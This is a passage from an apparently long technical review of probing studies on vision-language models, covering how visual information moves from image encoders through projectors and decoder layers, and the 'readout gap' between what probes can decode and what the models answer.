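| MiniLM | Imitating a model that fills in missing words | 34.4 | 68.0 | 60.2 |
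| Sentence-MiniLM | The same, then producing one vector per sentence | 34.0 | 57.6 | 22.8 |

All five encoders start with about the same score, because a word's embedding does not yet depend on its neighbours. CLIP's score then falls, while the other encoders build up grammatical information. A CLIP version with 1.2 billion weights, trained on five billion image-caption pairs, ended even lower, at 14.6. Sentence-MiniLM trained only on text and ended almost as low as CLIP, while FLAVA trained on images and did well, so training on images is not the cause. CLIP and Sentence-MiniLM were both trained with objectives that score only a single vector for the whole sentence.

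Two features of CLIP's design make its low score harder to interpret. First, its text encoder has a causal mask, so the hidden state of "the" cannot depend on the noun that follows. This makes it harder for the probe to attach words to later ones. At layer 6, it attached "the" and similar words correctly 18.1% of the time, against 84.0% for RoBERTa. The mask can't be the whole explanation, because the 1.2-billion-weight CLIP has a text encoder without one. Second, CLIP compares only the vector at the caption's end marker with the image. Its training does not directly favor keeping grammatical information in the other words' hidden states at the last layer, and some of that information may have moved to the end marker, which this probe does not read. The result is good evidence that the individual word states lose structure, but weaker evidence about the vector CLIP compares with the image.

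### Does training on images change what a language model knows?

Training a text encoder with images might give it information about the visible world that training on text alone does not. *Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) tests this with text-only questions, such as the usual colour of a banana. Its main method, which needs no training, compares the vector of "a picture of a [blank] banana" with the vectors of the same phrase containing each colour, and picks the colour whose vector is closest. With this method, CLIP's text encoder gave the expected colour for 84.3% of about fifty words. BERT, a text-only encoder, scored 35.3% by filling in the blank directly, as it was trained to do.

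CLIP did far worse on tasks unrelated to appearance. Given ten options for the missing verb in a sentence from a children's book, it chose correctly 13.4% of the time, compared with 89.8% for BERT. The method probably accounts for much of that gap, because BERT's score fell to 4.8% when Alper and colleagues tested it with the vector comparison. CLIP's low score therefore reveals little about what information its encoder contains.

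The differences between the models shrink when all are tested the same way, with linear probes. In the supplement, Alper and colleagues trained probes to judge whether a person mentioned in a sentence would be visible in a picture of the scene, as Riley would be in "Alex cutting Riley's hair" but not in "Alex painting Riley's house". CLIP's AUC was 0.822 and BERT's was 0.789. With 200 test sentences, each figure has a standard error of about 0.03, so the gap could be due to chance. BERT was clearly better at judging whether one sentence contradicts another, scoring 0.754 against CLIP's 0.696 on a much larger test set.

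Captions might also mention typical colours more often than other text does. Alper and colleagues checked this by finding the colour that most often comes before each noun in 2.3 billion web captions. This colour was correct for 54.9% of the single-word nouns on the colour list, well below CLIP's accuracy. The comparison doesn't include an encoder trained on the captions without the pictures, which would be a cleaner control.

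The visual counterpart asks whether training with language changes an image encoder. In *Localization vs. Semantics*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers on the average of each encoder's vectors inside the annotated box around an object. Encoders trained with text were better at naming the object and its attributes. On attributes, CLIP scored 61.2 and MAE, an encoder trained only to fill in missing parts of images, scored 52.6 (mean average precision, out of 100). MAE did best at finding and outlining objects, which the researchers tested with larger, non-linear networks instead of linear probes. MoCo v3, the other image-only encoder, was often no better at this than the encoders trained with text, so MAE's advantage may come more from its method than from training without language. CLIP was also trained on 400 million captioned images and MAE only on the images in ImageNet,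 so CLIP's advantage on attributes may come partly from larger and more varied data.

These studies are several years old and concern separate encoders. In current models, training on images changes the language decoder itself, so the decoder can be compared before and after. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) compares Qwen2.5 with its vision-trained version, Qwen2.5-VL, and Mistral Nemo with Pixtral. The models read short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, in shuffled order, and had to say how many of each shape the program would draw. This is a stricter test than a caption because the text determines the answer without stating it, so a model has to work out which lines join up and whether the corners are square.

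The vision-trained models did much better when given the finished drawing than when given only the code, where they did about as well as their text-only counterparts. The researchers also trained linear probes on the averaged hidden states at each layer to predict the number of rectangles or trapeziums, from zero to eight. Probes on the vision-trained decoders typically did no better than probes on the text-only ones. Both did better than probes on a randomly initialised decoder, so they detected information learned in training.

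They also fitted linear maps between the hidden states for each program and the vector for its drawing from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. If a decoder represented the drawing's appearance as it processed the code, its hidden states should be easier to match to that vector. Again, the results for the vision-trained decoders were close to those for the text-only ones, as they were on ordinary photographs and their captions.

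Averaging over a long program may hide the shapes from every probe, which would make two models look alike even if they differ. But the models' answers also showed no difference, and another experiment suggests that they could have done better. Singh and colleagues trained a copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to produce, from the code alone, the hidden states that the original produced from the drawing. The training included no questions about shapes and no counts, and no drawing had more than four shapes. The copy counted better from code than either original model, even with up to eight shapes, although the gain was modest when the prompt included worked examples. The decoder could therefore use a more visual representation of text, which its ordinary training on images had not given it. These results come from one artificial task and two families of models. The researchers left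 out LLaVA because it scored only 6% even with the drawing.

An image can also make a property of the text harder for a probe to decode. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* compared human and model ratings of how concrete a word is, or how easily it brings a picture to mind. Without an image, the vision-trained Qwen2.5-VL was further from the human ratings than the text-only Qwen2.5, with a typical error of 0.98 against 0.75 on a five-point concreteness scale. Adding a matching photograph to each word helped Qwen2.5-VL on concrete words but raised its error on abstract ones from 0.77 to 1.07. Probes trained to predict the human ratings from Qwen2.5-VL's text tokens were less accurate at every layer with a photograph than with no image, a white image or random noise.

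The photographs may have overwritten the model's information about the words, but the probes alone don't establish that. A white image is the same for every word, so it shifts all the hidden states in the same way, while each photograph shifts them differently. A probe trained on only about 2,000 words would have more trouble separating the ratings from that extra variation, even if the hidden states still encoded them all. Training the probes on many different photographs for each word, so that they could learn to ignore the picture, would help tell these explanations apart.

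## What happens to visual information inside the decoder?

The decoder processes image and text as one sequence, so a photograph can make a probe on the words next to it less accurate. The score of any probe on the decoder therefore depends on which layer and position it reads. When a 30-token question follows an image, LLaVA-1.5 7B computes 606 hidden states in each of its 32 layers, or 19,392 in total.

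Most studies group token positions into image tokens, question tokens and the answer position. Under a causal mask, image tokens that come before the question cannot depend on it, so a probe on those tokens can recover what the picture shows but not what the user asked.

Some models don't apply a causal mask to the image and prompt. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026) measured the average attention weight from image tokens to text tokens. It was exactly zero in Qwen2-VL, as a causal mask requires. In PaliGemma2-10B it was 0.061, far above the 0.0005 between image tokens, because PaliGemma's developers let image and prompt tokens attend to each other in both directions. A probe on PaliGemma's image tokens may therefore pick up information from the prompt.

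### What the projector passes on

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2023) showed early on how simple a connector can be. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, they linked image encoders to language models with a linear map. If the projector is a matrix *A*, a linear probe on its output computes

W(Ah) + b = (WA)h + b

which is also a linear probe on the encoder's vector *h*. With unlimited training data, a linear projector therefore can't raise the accuracy of a linear probe. With LLaVA-1.5's non-linear projector, accuracy can move in either direction.

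Trained probes can mostly still recover visual properties after the projector, including dog breeds in LLaVA-1.5 and the properties of diagrams in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*. But the information is spread unevenly over the tokens. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared each projected token with the embedding of every word in the decoder's vocabulary, without training a probe. Only about 60% of the tokens carried anything specific to the image, and the rest were nearly identical across images.

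Removing the largest group of these repetitive tokens, about 30% of the total, raised LLaVA-1.5's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. Repetitive tokens do little harm to a probe on the average of all tokens, since they add almost the same vector to every image and the probe's bias term can absorb it. They affect a probe on a single position more, which may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' flower probes did so poorly on individual image tokens.

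Only about 2% of the projected tokens inside an object's annotated box had the object's name among their closest words when they entered the decoder, and about 10% did after the seventh layer. This fits Neo and colleagues' observation that the words closest to the projector's output usually make no sense. A linear probe can still succeed on such tokens because it needs only a consistent direction for "dog", which can be far from the word's embedding.

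Projected image tokens also have large norms, and an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, so the early layers change image tokens very little. When Fan and colleagues shrank the tokens to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them about as much as they change text, but the model understood images less well. They also trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 whose image tokens skipped the early layers. The original model's average score was 52.7, compared with 53.3 when image tokens entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10. The first few layers are evidently unnecessary for image tokens, at least if the rest of the model can adapt during training.

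Shanbhag and colleagues found similar stability in PaliGemma-3B. Image tokens barely changed direction from one layer to the next until about layer 11 of 18. Copying the image tokens' hidden states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 also hardly altered the model's output, which the researchers took as proof that the representations stay the same. But the result could also mean that the late layers make little use of the image tokens.

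### Image tokens stay readable after the model stops using them

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on LLaVA-NeXT 7B to sort photographs into the thousand ImageNet categories. The probe at each layer took the average of the image tokens as input. Accuracy was high throughout the decoder, similar to that of classifiers trained on dedicated image encoders.

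They also tested whether the model uses these representations. They subtracted the average hidden state of one category from that of another and added the difference to every image token of a photograph from the first category. When they pushed a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. The effect was strongest in the early layers and faded in later ones.

Setting all the image tokens to zero ruined the model's descriptions in early layers but had a negligible effect after layer 12. This suggests that the image's content has moved to the text tokens by then, as does the fading effect of the added vectors. The zeroing result is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a language model rated the descriptions for coherence, and a fluent description of the wrong scene could also get a high rating. If the content has moved, the probes at layers 13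 to 32 were detecting a category that the model no longer needed from those positions.

### When the image reaches the question

The category is readable early at LLaVA's image tokens but reaches the question tokens much later. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found this in *Too Late to Recall* while studying why models recall facts less well from a picture than from a name. They asked 14 models factual questions about pictured things, kept only the cases in which the model could identify the thing, and compared the answers with those of a text-only counterpart given the name. Eleven models did worse with the picture. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 19% correctly, against 30% for its language model, while Gemma-3-12B scored 40% with either the picture or the name.

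This explanation rests on earlier research into text models, which found that feed-forward steps in the early layers retrieve facts at the tokens that name a subject. If the prompt contains the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", those layers can retrieve the fact that it is in Argentina. If the prompt shows a photograph instead, the model first has to identify the glacier. If it does so only in the middle layers, the early layers that store the fact have already run.

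Venhoff and colleagues took 2,500 photographs from 50 ImageNet categories and had GPT-4.1 write a factual question for each. They averaged the hidden states of the question tokens at each layer and trained a linear probe to predict the photograph's category. In LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B and in LLaVA-MORE, a LLaVA model built on Llama 3.1, the probe's accuracy was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy was high at every layer.

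GPT-4.1 saw the category name when it wrote each question, so the wording may hint at the answer. But the probes on the LLaVA models had access to the same hints and still failed in the early layers, so the hints are unlikely to explain the difference between models.

Some causal evidence also supports the early layers' role. For each of the three LLaVA models, the researchers chose 100 questions that the language model answered correctly but the vision-language model did not. They then copied the early feed-forward outputs from the language model, which had read the name, into the vision-language model. This recovered 35% of the difference on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. Late recognition therefore seems to explain part of the loss, but much of it remains unexplained.

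Asking a model to reason in writing before answering gives it another chance to recall the fact, since it can write the name down and then read it as text. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 28% to 43% and Pixtral-12B's from 36% to 48%, but LLaVA-1.5 7B's fell from 19% to 18%.

### What the answer position shows

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, used probes at the answer position to infer what each layer does. They asked models "Does this image show an animal?" about photographs of dogs and trained a probe at every layer to predict the breed. The model only had to recognise an animal, but the probes could also predict the breed from the token that produces "yes". At test time, Yu and Lee kept the probes fixed and changed the question.

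In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the changes had these effects:

- Replacing "show" with "feature" made little difference in layers 1–4 but cut accuracy by about 40% at layer 13. Accuracy recovered in the later layers.
- Replacing "animal" with "plane", which changes the correct answer to "no", kept accuracy low in the later layers too.
- Asking for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no lowered accuracy in the early-middle layers. It rose again over layers 12–15 and then fell.

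Yu and Lee infer from these curves that layers 1–4 process the image, layers 5–11 combine it with the wording of the question, layers 12–15 determine the answer and the remaining layers put it into the required format. (Elsewhere in the paper, the second stage runs to layer 13.) A LLaVA-NeXT model built on Llama 3 showed much the same pattern. In Qwen2-VL, the wording of the question began to matter at layer 2, and the stage that determines the answer ran from about layer 10 to layer 20.

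The curves show where the hidden state depends on the wording, but the names of the stages go further than that. Suppose changing a word shifts the hidden state of every image by the same vector δ. The probe's scores become

W(h + δ) + b = (Wh + b) + Wδ

The last term adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each breed. It can make the probe misclassify many beagles even though the breed is exactly as readable as before, and refitting *b* would restore accuracy. Training new probes on the altered questions would show whether a drop in accuracy comes from such a shift or from a loss of information.

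*Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida, 2026) compares token positions by training four linear probes at every decoder layer of Qwen2.5-VL 32B, Gemma 3 27B and LLaVA-NeXT 13B. There is one probe each for the average of the image tokens, the average of the question tokens, the average of all tokens, and the last token alone. The probes answer yes-or-no questions about documents and simple images, and most tasks have 100,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples.

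The last token usually gave the best results. For Qwen2.5-VL 32B, its scores were, in percent:

| Task | Best probe on the last token | Model's response |
|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 92.8 | 68.0 |
| Checking the spelling of a word | 79.8 | 54.4 |
| Identifying part of a page | 92.9 | 66.5 |
| Comparing elements of a chart | 70.5 | 63.3 |

The response scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that the smallest model in the same family had got wrong. Each probe score comes from whichever of the 64 layers did best on the test set, but the test set is large enough that choosing the layer this way can add only about a point.

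Probes on the image tokens stayed close to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The tokens may still have contained the relevant information. For example, if a picture shows the word "Spencerian" and the question is "Is the text in the image 'Spencerlan'?", the image tokens could encode the word perfectly and the probe would still fail, because the answer depends on the question, which those tokens have no access to. Kawasaki and colleagues suggest this explanation, along with the loss of local detail from averaging.

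Probes on the question tokens often did well in the early layers. In the spelling task, though, the wrong options are misreadings that the small model produced, and many are presumably not real words, so a probe could learn to answer "no" to a misspelling without using the image.

Probe accuracy on the last token rose in a few sharp steps and often peaked before the final layer. Within each model, the steps came at about the same layers across tasks. Kawasaki and colleagues suggest that the last layers prepare the next word, which makes the yes-or-no signal less clean. They then trained selected layers of Qwen2.5-VL 32B on the tasks. For identifying parts of a page, training the lower layers and then the middle ones raised the model's response accuracy from 66.5% to 88.3%, while the best probe's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.3%. The information was already linearly decodable, and training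 mainly improved the model's answers.

### How much the decoder can repair

The decoder can also build up visual information that the encoder left incomplete. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested this with parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. A patch of fur is hard to recognise as an ear without the rest of the cat, so recognising it depends on combining information across patches.

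Instead of training a probe, they applied the decoder's own vocabulary matrix to the hidden states of the image tokens, a method called the logit lens, and checked how highly the word "ear" ranked. With a vocabulary of *V* words, their score for a part is

1 − log(rank) / log(V)

taken at the best patch in the region. For a vocabulary of 32,000 words, the typical score of about 80% corresponds to a rank of about eight. The score therefore measures how close a patch comes to naming the part, which is stricter than asking whether a trained probe could identify it.

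The researchers then blocked attention between the patches of each part and the rest of the image, in the encoder, the decoder or both. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, blocking it in the decoder alone lowered the scores only slightly, because the encoder had already supplied the context. Blocking it in the encoder alone also did limited damage, because the decoder recovered most of the loss. The scores collapsed when attention was blocked in both.

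The decoder fully compensated when the last six of the encoder's 24 layers were blocked, but it recovered less as more layers were blocked. With only the first six intact, it did little better than with none. Scores also rose later in the decoder when more encoder layers were blocked, possibly because the decoder needed more layers to finish the processing. LLaVA-1.5 7B and BakLLaVA, which have smaller decoders, did not fully recover even when only the last six encoder layers were blocked.

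This is consistent with the rule that processing cannot add information about the image, because the other patches still showed the cat and the decoder's attention could bring that context to the ear. However, the causal mask limited each patch to context from earlier ones.

### Training can make depth harder to read

Further training can also make visual information less accessible. In *From Recovery to Drop-off*, Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026) compared Molmo2-ER, a vision-language model, with MolmoAct2-LIBERO, a version trained further to control a robot arm. At every decoder layer, they trained a probe on the image tokens to predict how far away each part of the scene was. The probe was a nonlinear image-processing network with 41.8 million parameters, so its scores show what a fairly powerful probe can recover.

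The score is the share of pixels whose predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of a reference distance, after adjusting for overall scale and offset. The reference distances came from another AI model, so the score measures agreement with that model.

| Decoder layer | Molmo2-ER | MolmoAct2-LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.712 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 0.663 | 0.566 |
| 23 | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| 32 | 0.754 | 0.576 |
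| 35 (last) | 0.752 | 0.506 |

The robot version was worse at all 36 layers, and the gap widened sharply at the end. Molmo2-ER's dip and recovery resemble what Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) found in ordinary vision-language models, as described by Hackett and colleagues. In those models, the adapter degraded the features needed to outline objects, and later decoder layers restored them.

To find the cause of the late drop, Hackett and colleagues deleted the output of the feed-forward steps in the last three layers, which raised the robot version's final score from 0.506 to 0.584. Deleting attention outputs in the same layers raised the score by 0.031, and deleting feed-forward outputs in Molmo2-ER raised its score by 0.015. The late feed-forward steps therefore seem to interfere with depth in the robot version, although each result comes from a single training run of the probe.

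Depth also became much harder to read with a linear probe in the robot version's last layers. The researchers avoided comparing linear scores between the two models, because robot training may have changed how linearly the model stores depth as well as how much of it remains. Even in the non-linear scores, the collapse at the last layer doesn't show that the robot can no longer use depth, because no later layer reads the final layer's hidden states at image positions, and the part of the model that produces the arm's movements draws on attention data from every layer.

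### Models with no image encoder

Some recent models have no image encoder to compare with the decoder. In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) studied three such models, Gemma 4 12B, EVE and Fuyu, which feed lightly processed image patches directly into the decoder. They also tested Chameleon, which converts an image into a sequence of discrete codes. They averaged the image tokens at each layer and trained linear probes to recognise 31 concepts, using 40 images per concept.

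In Gemma 4 12B, probe accuracy rose from 8.4% at layer 0 to a peak of 95.5% at layer 21. Guessing gives 3.2%. Accuracy rose from 23.5% to 92.6% in EVE and from 9.7% to 91.3% in Fuyu. Chameleon also started low and peaked at layer 8. Qwen3-VL, which has an image encoder, was already at 94.2% at layer 0.

At layer 0 the patches are still close to the original pixels, so a low score there doesn't mean that information is missing. The early decoder layers have to do the work that an encoder does in other models, and Ogata and Nakashima call these layers a virtual encoder. Their similarity measurements support the comparison. The first layers of Gemma 4, EVE and Fuyu organised images most like the first layers of DINOv2, while Qwen3-VL's layer 0 most resembled DINOv2's layer 19.

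They also tested where each model stops depending on its image tokens by adding strong noise to the tokens at one layer at a time and asking whether the image showed something alive. In Gemma 4 12B, noise at any layer up to 22 reduced accuracy to 64.5%, the score for always giving the more common answer. With noise at layer 24 or later, accuracy was at least 95%. Changing the strength of the noise fourfold did not change where accuracy recovered. Chameleon's accuracy fell to the same level with noise at any layer up to 7 and recovered between layers 8 and 11. This test is more convincing than rating the coherence of a description, because the model has to get the content right.

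For these models, comparing "visual space" with "decoder space" means comparing layers of one network. Researchers have to find the boundary between the two by experiment, and it can differ between types of input. Gemma 4 12B also takes in sound without an encoder. Probe scores on its audio tokens rose from 5.2% to 87.7% by layer 6 but fell to 36.1% by the last layer.

### Which patterns depend on the design?

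Visual information moves from image tokens to text tokens in models with and without an encoder. This happens after about layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-NeXT, near layer 23 of 48 in Gemma 4 and at layers 8–11 in Chameleon. In a related pattern, probes at the answer position improve most in the middle or later layers of LLaVA, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and the small models in the driving study.

Image positions change differently across models after the handover. The category stays readable in LLaVA-NeXT, concepts become harder to read in Chameleon, and depth becomes easier to read in Molmo2-ER. High accuracy from layer 0 is specific to models with an image encoder, and image tokens that are unaffected by the question are specific to models with a causal mask. Yu and Lee also warn that their stages may not apply to models such as BLIP-2, which process the image further in a separate transformer before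 the decoder.

Image content reaches the text earlier in some models than in others, but the reason is disputed. Yu and Lee found that Qwen2-VL combines image and question sooner than LLaVA does, and attribute this to the design of its language model. Venhoff and colleagues also found an early start in Qwen2.5-VL, but attribute it to training on more than four trillion tokens of multimodal data. Two other models support the training explanation, though not decisively, because the models differ in many respects at once. Gemma-3-12B, which has a different language model and was trained on images from the beginning, also starts early. LLaVA-MORE has a newer language model than LLaVA but does not start early. Training a LLaVA-style model on top of a Qwen language model, with LLaVA's much smaller dataset, would separate the two explanations.

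## Why can a probe be right when the model is wrong?

When Kawasaki and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL 32B to identify part of a page, their best probe on the last token was 26.4 points more accurate than the model. This difference is the readout gap, a probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's own response on the same items.

A model may call a beagle a foxhound even though a probe identifies the breed correctly. Such a readout gap can have several causes, which need different fixes.

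- The image tokens may contain the breed, but attention doesn't carry it to the answer position.
- The breed may reach the answer position in a form that the remaining layers don't turn into the word "beagle".
- The answer format may get in the way. A model that leans towards the letter A will often choose A even when its scores contain some evidence for C.
- The probe may have help that the model lacks, such as a box drawn around the dog or a thousand labelled dogs to learn from.

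Several of these causes can apply at once, so the size of a gap doesn't identify its cause. Researchers try to separate them by controlling what the probe can read. An input-matched probe reads only the positions the model answers from, usually the answer position. A privileged probe gets extra help, most often the annotated location of the object in question. If the privileged probe succeeds where the input-matched probe fails, either the information never reached the answer position or the privileged probe succeeded because of the extra help.

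The usual check for a biased answer format is output calibration. For a question with four lettered options, let ℓ be the list of log-probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D. Calibration fits a small classifier to these four numbers, using examples set aside for the purpose:

ŷ = argmax (Cℓ + b)

The matrix *C* has 16 entries and *b* has four, so calibration fits only 20 numbers. Suppose a question has two options, and the log-probability of A exceeds that of B by 3 when A is correct and by 1 when B is correct. The model then always answers A and is right half the time, but subtracting 2 from the difference makes every answer correct. If calibration closes a readout gap, the output already distinguished the cases and a bias hid the distinction. If the gap remains, the probe is using information in the hidden state that a linear correction of the four scores can't recover. The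 whole-vocabulary regression by Theodoridis and colleagues extends the idea to every word the model could write.

### Encoders that outperform the models built on them

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured the readout gap on tasks that need good vision but little knowledge. They used four models with the same language model, Vicuna, but different image encoders: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP (trained on captioned images, like CLIP) and a classifier trained on ImageNet. The developers had trained only the projector, so each model's encoder was identical to the standalone version.

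In three of the tasks, the model sees a point labelled REF in one picture and four points labelled A to D in another, and has to choose the one that matches REF. The match can be the same spot in two photographs of one scene, the same part of two different animals, or two parts with the same function, such as handles. To read the answer from the encoder, the researchers compared its vectors at the five points and chose the option with the highest cosine similarity to REF, which required no training. The readouts for art style and for finding the odd object out also compared vectors directly. Only the depth task needed a trained readout, a non-linear network that estimates the distance of every pixel.

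The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the encoders and the models built on them.

| Task | Guessing | DINOv2 readout | DINOv2 model | CLIP readout | CLIP model | CLIP model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Same spot in two photographs | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Same part of two objects | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
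| Parts with the same function | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Same art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Odd object out | 32.5 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

The readout beat the model's response on every task with every encoder. Averaged over the four encoders, the gap ranged from 15 points for matching parts to 45 points for matching spots. Probe capacity can't explain the gap on the five tasks whose readouts involved no training. But SigLIP's readout scored only 24.8% on parts with the same function, which is no better than guessing.

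The gap also changes which encoder looks best. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it was not the best on any. Developers who choose encoders by testing finished models could therefore reject one that represents these properties well. Fu and colleagues found the same gap in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

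They then tested three explanations. The projector or the decoder might degrade the visual information, so they repeated four of the readouts on the image tokens after the projector and after each decoder layer. The scores mostly held up throughout. The exceptions were DINOv2's scores for art style and for parts with the same function, which dropped sharply in the last layer, perhaps because that layer prepares the next word.

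The model might also not understand the question. Prompt tuning can test this by putting trainable vectors in front of the prompt and fitting them on examples of the task, leaving the model's weights unchanged. This lets training find an instruction that no human would write. With 1,000 training examples, one vector helped slightly, and using five or ten helped little more.

Finally, Fu and colleagues trained one component at a time. On most tasks, training the language model raised accuracy more than training the projector or the encoder. It also made the model's choice of letters more balanced. On the task of matching spots, about 49% of the original model's answers would have had to move to another letter for the shares of A, B, C and D to match those among the correct answers. That figure fell to 12% after training the language model and to 36% after training the projector, but it did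 not fall after training the encoder. They also observed that attention in the trained language model concentrated more on the marked points.

They conclude that the language model is the limiting factor. The fine-tuning results show where training can repair the fault, but the fault may have arisen elsewhere. In 2024, Zhang, Unell and colleagues brought LLaVA-1.5 level with its encoder at recognising ImageNet classes by training only the projector. The observation about attention suggests, more specifically, that the model has trouble finding the points. In the matching tasks, the readouts had an advantage because the researchers looked up the vectors at the correct coordinates, while the model has to find five small labels by itself in two pictures stitched into one image 224 pixels high. Stitching is only part of the problem, because Fu and colleagues also tested models that accept several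 separate images on the odd-object task, and the best of them, Qwen-VL, scored 43.0%, compared with 59.8% using DINOv2's vectors.

### Readable at the image tokens, missing at the answer

Fu and colleagues report that visual information survives throughout the decoder, while Chandhok and colleagues conclude in *Response Wide Shut?* that the decoder loses it. Both findings can hold because Fu and colleagues probed the image tokens, whereas Chandhok and colleagues averaged the tokens of the model's reply for their decoder probe. Each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, so the image tokens can keep the encoder's information up to the last layer without any of it reaching the reply.

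Second, the readout in the matching tasks requires comparing two vectors, and the researchers did that comparison themselves. The image tokens can hold an accurate description of each point even if the model never works out which two points correspond. "Accessible" then means that the information needed to work out the answer is accessible.

### A test with matched inputs

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) is the most controlled test so far of where the answer is lost, and it uses the same kind of four-option matching question. The open models tested encode each image separately, so they can compare images only in the decoder, where tokens of the second image can attend to tokens of the first.

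There were three kinds of questions, each about a pair of pictures. In the synthetic kind, the second picture contains exact copies of four shapes from the first at new positions, and the model has to find the copy of the shape labelled REF. The shapes are either random squiggles or nameable outlines. In the other two kinds, the model has to match either the same spot in two photographs of one scene or the same part of two different photographed objects of one type (semantic correspondence).

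Zhang compared four scores on each kind:

- the model's response, taken as the letter with the highest probability;
- the response after output calibration;
- an input-matched probe, a linear classifier on the hidden state at the answer position, reduced to 256 dimensions, with the layer and the penalty chosen by cross-validation on development data;
- a privileged region readout, which compares the image tokens at the annotated locations of REF and the four options.

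Most tests had 1,000 development and 1,000 test items. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were as follows, in percent for the first two columns and in percentage points for the others:

| Question | Response | Answer-position probe | Probe minus calibrated response | Region readout minus probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied squiggles | 41 | 64 | +21.3 | +36.0 |
| Same spot in two photographs | 77.0 | 80.4 | +2.6 | +5.8 |
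| Same part of two objects | 43.8 | 43.3 | −2.7 | +16.3 |

On copied squiggles, the region readout scored 100%, so comparing only the readout and the response would give a gap of 59 points. Most of that gap is uninformative, because the readout measures whether the pictures contain a match, which they always do by design. REF and its copy have identical pixels, so the readout was already near its ceiling at the output of the image encoder.

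The smaller gap at the answer position is better evidence about the model. Calibration raised the response's accuracy by only a point or two, which leaves 21.3 points (95% interval 17.9 to 24.6) that a preference for certain letters doesn't explain. The gap between the probe and the calibrated response was between 15 and 25 points in every model except the smallest, Qwen3-VL-2B, where it was 6.

The probe could still owe its lead to its training, since it learned from labelled examples of the task and had many more numbers to work with than the four scores used in calibration. Zhang responds that the same probe, with the same procedure, gained at most 2.6 points on the photographs. If extra capacity were enough to create a gap, it should have done so there too. This is a strong argument against a general artefact, though training a probe may help more on one task than on another.

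Whether a shape has a name doesn't explain the gap either. Shahgir and colleagues (2026) had argued that models struggle most with shapes that have no name, and reported that Qwen3-VL-2B answered 29.0% of squiggle questions correctly while a probe at the annotated locations reached 74.2%. With input-matched probes, Zhang found almost the same gap for nameable shapes as for squiggles, since both the model and the probe scored higher on nameable shapes. Qwen3-VL-8B can also name the REF shape and find the letter of a named shape as separate tasks. The product of its two accuracies is about 82%, but it reached only 63% on the combined question.

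Semantic correspondence fails differently. The probe at the answer position was no better than the calibrated response, so the model had not worked out a better answer there than the one it gave. The region readout scored higher than the probe by 16.3 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, 25.9 in InternVL3.5-8B and 14.3 in Gemma-3-12B. Zhang had set 15 points in advance as the threshold for counting the information as present, which Gemma just missed. These readouts used pictures without the drawn labels, because in one model the labels alone accounted for most of the score on photographs of a single scene. The image tokens therefore contain more information about the matching parts than reaches the answer position. However, the readout is given the regions to compare and does the comparison itself, so its lead over the probe doesn't show how much of the match the decoder had computed.

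Training gave further evidence that the comparison is the weak step. Zhang selected 32 attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention step) through which the second picture's tokens attend to the first's, and trained only the parts that determine where these heads attend. After 2,000 examples, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on semantic correspondence rose from 43.0% to 71.2%. The image encoder was unchanged, so its output must already have contained enough information for the higher score. Training the same number of random heads in the same layers gave 67.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing those particular heads.

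Zhang also tested whether the model uses the signal that the probe reads on copied shapes. A linear probe for four options depends on only three directions in the hidden state. In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, Zhang removed the component along those directions at the answer position or amplified it by a factor of two or four. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, no more than after similar edits along random directions. The output therefore doesn't seem to depend on those directions at that layer, even when the signal is amplified.

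The edit is weaker evidence than it seems, because it also changed almost nothing for two photographs of one scene, where Qwen3-VL-8B answers 77% of the questions correctly and so must be using some signal. Removing one copy of a signal may have no effect if the model has others. To check whether the layer matters at all, Zhang pushed the hidden state towards the output direction of a different letter, and even the strongest push changed only 2.8% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on squiggles. An edit that late in the network, at one position, could have little effect whatever its direction.

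### How many errors have the evidence behind them?

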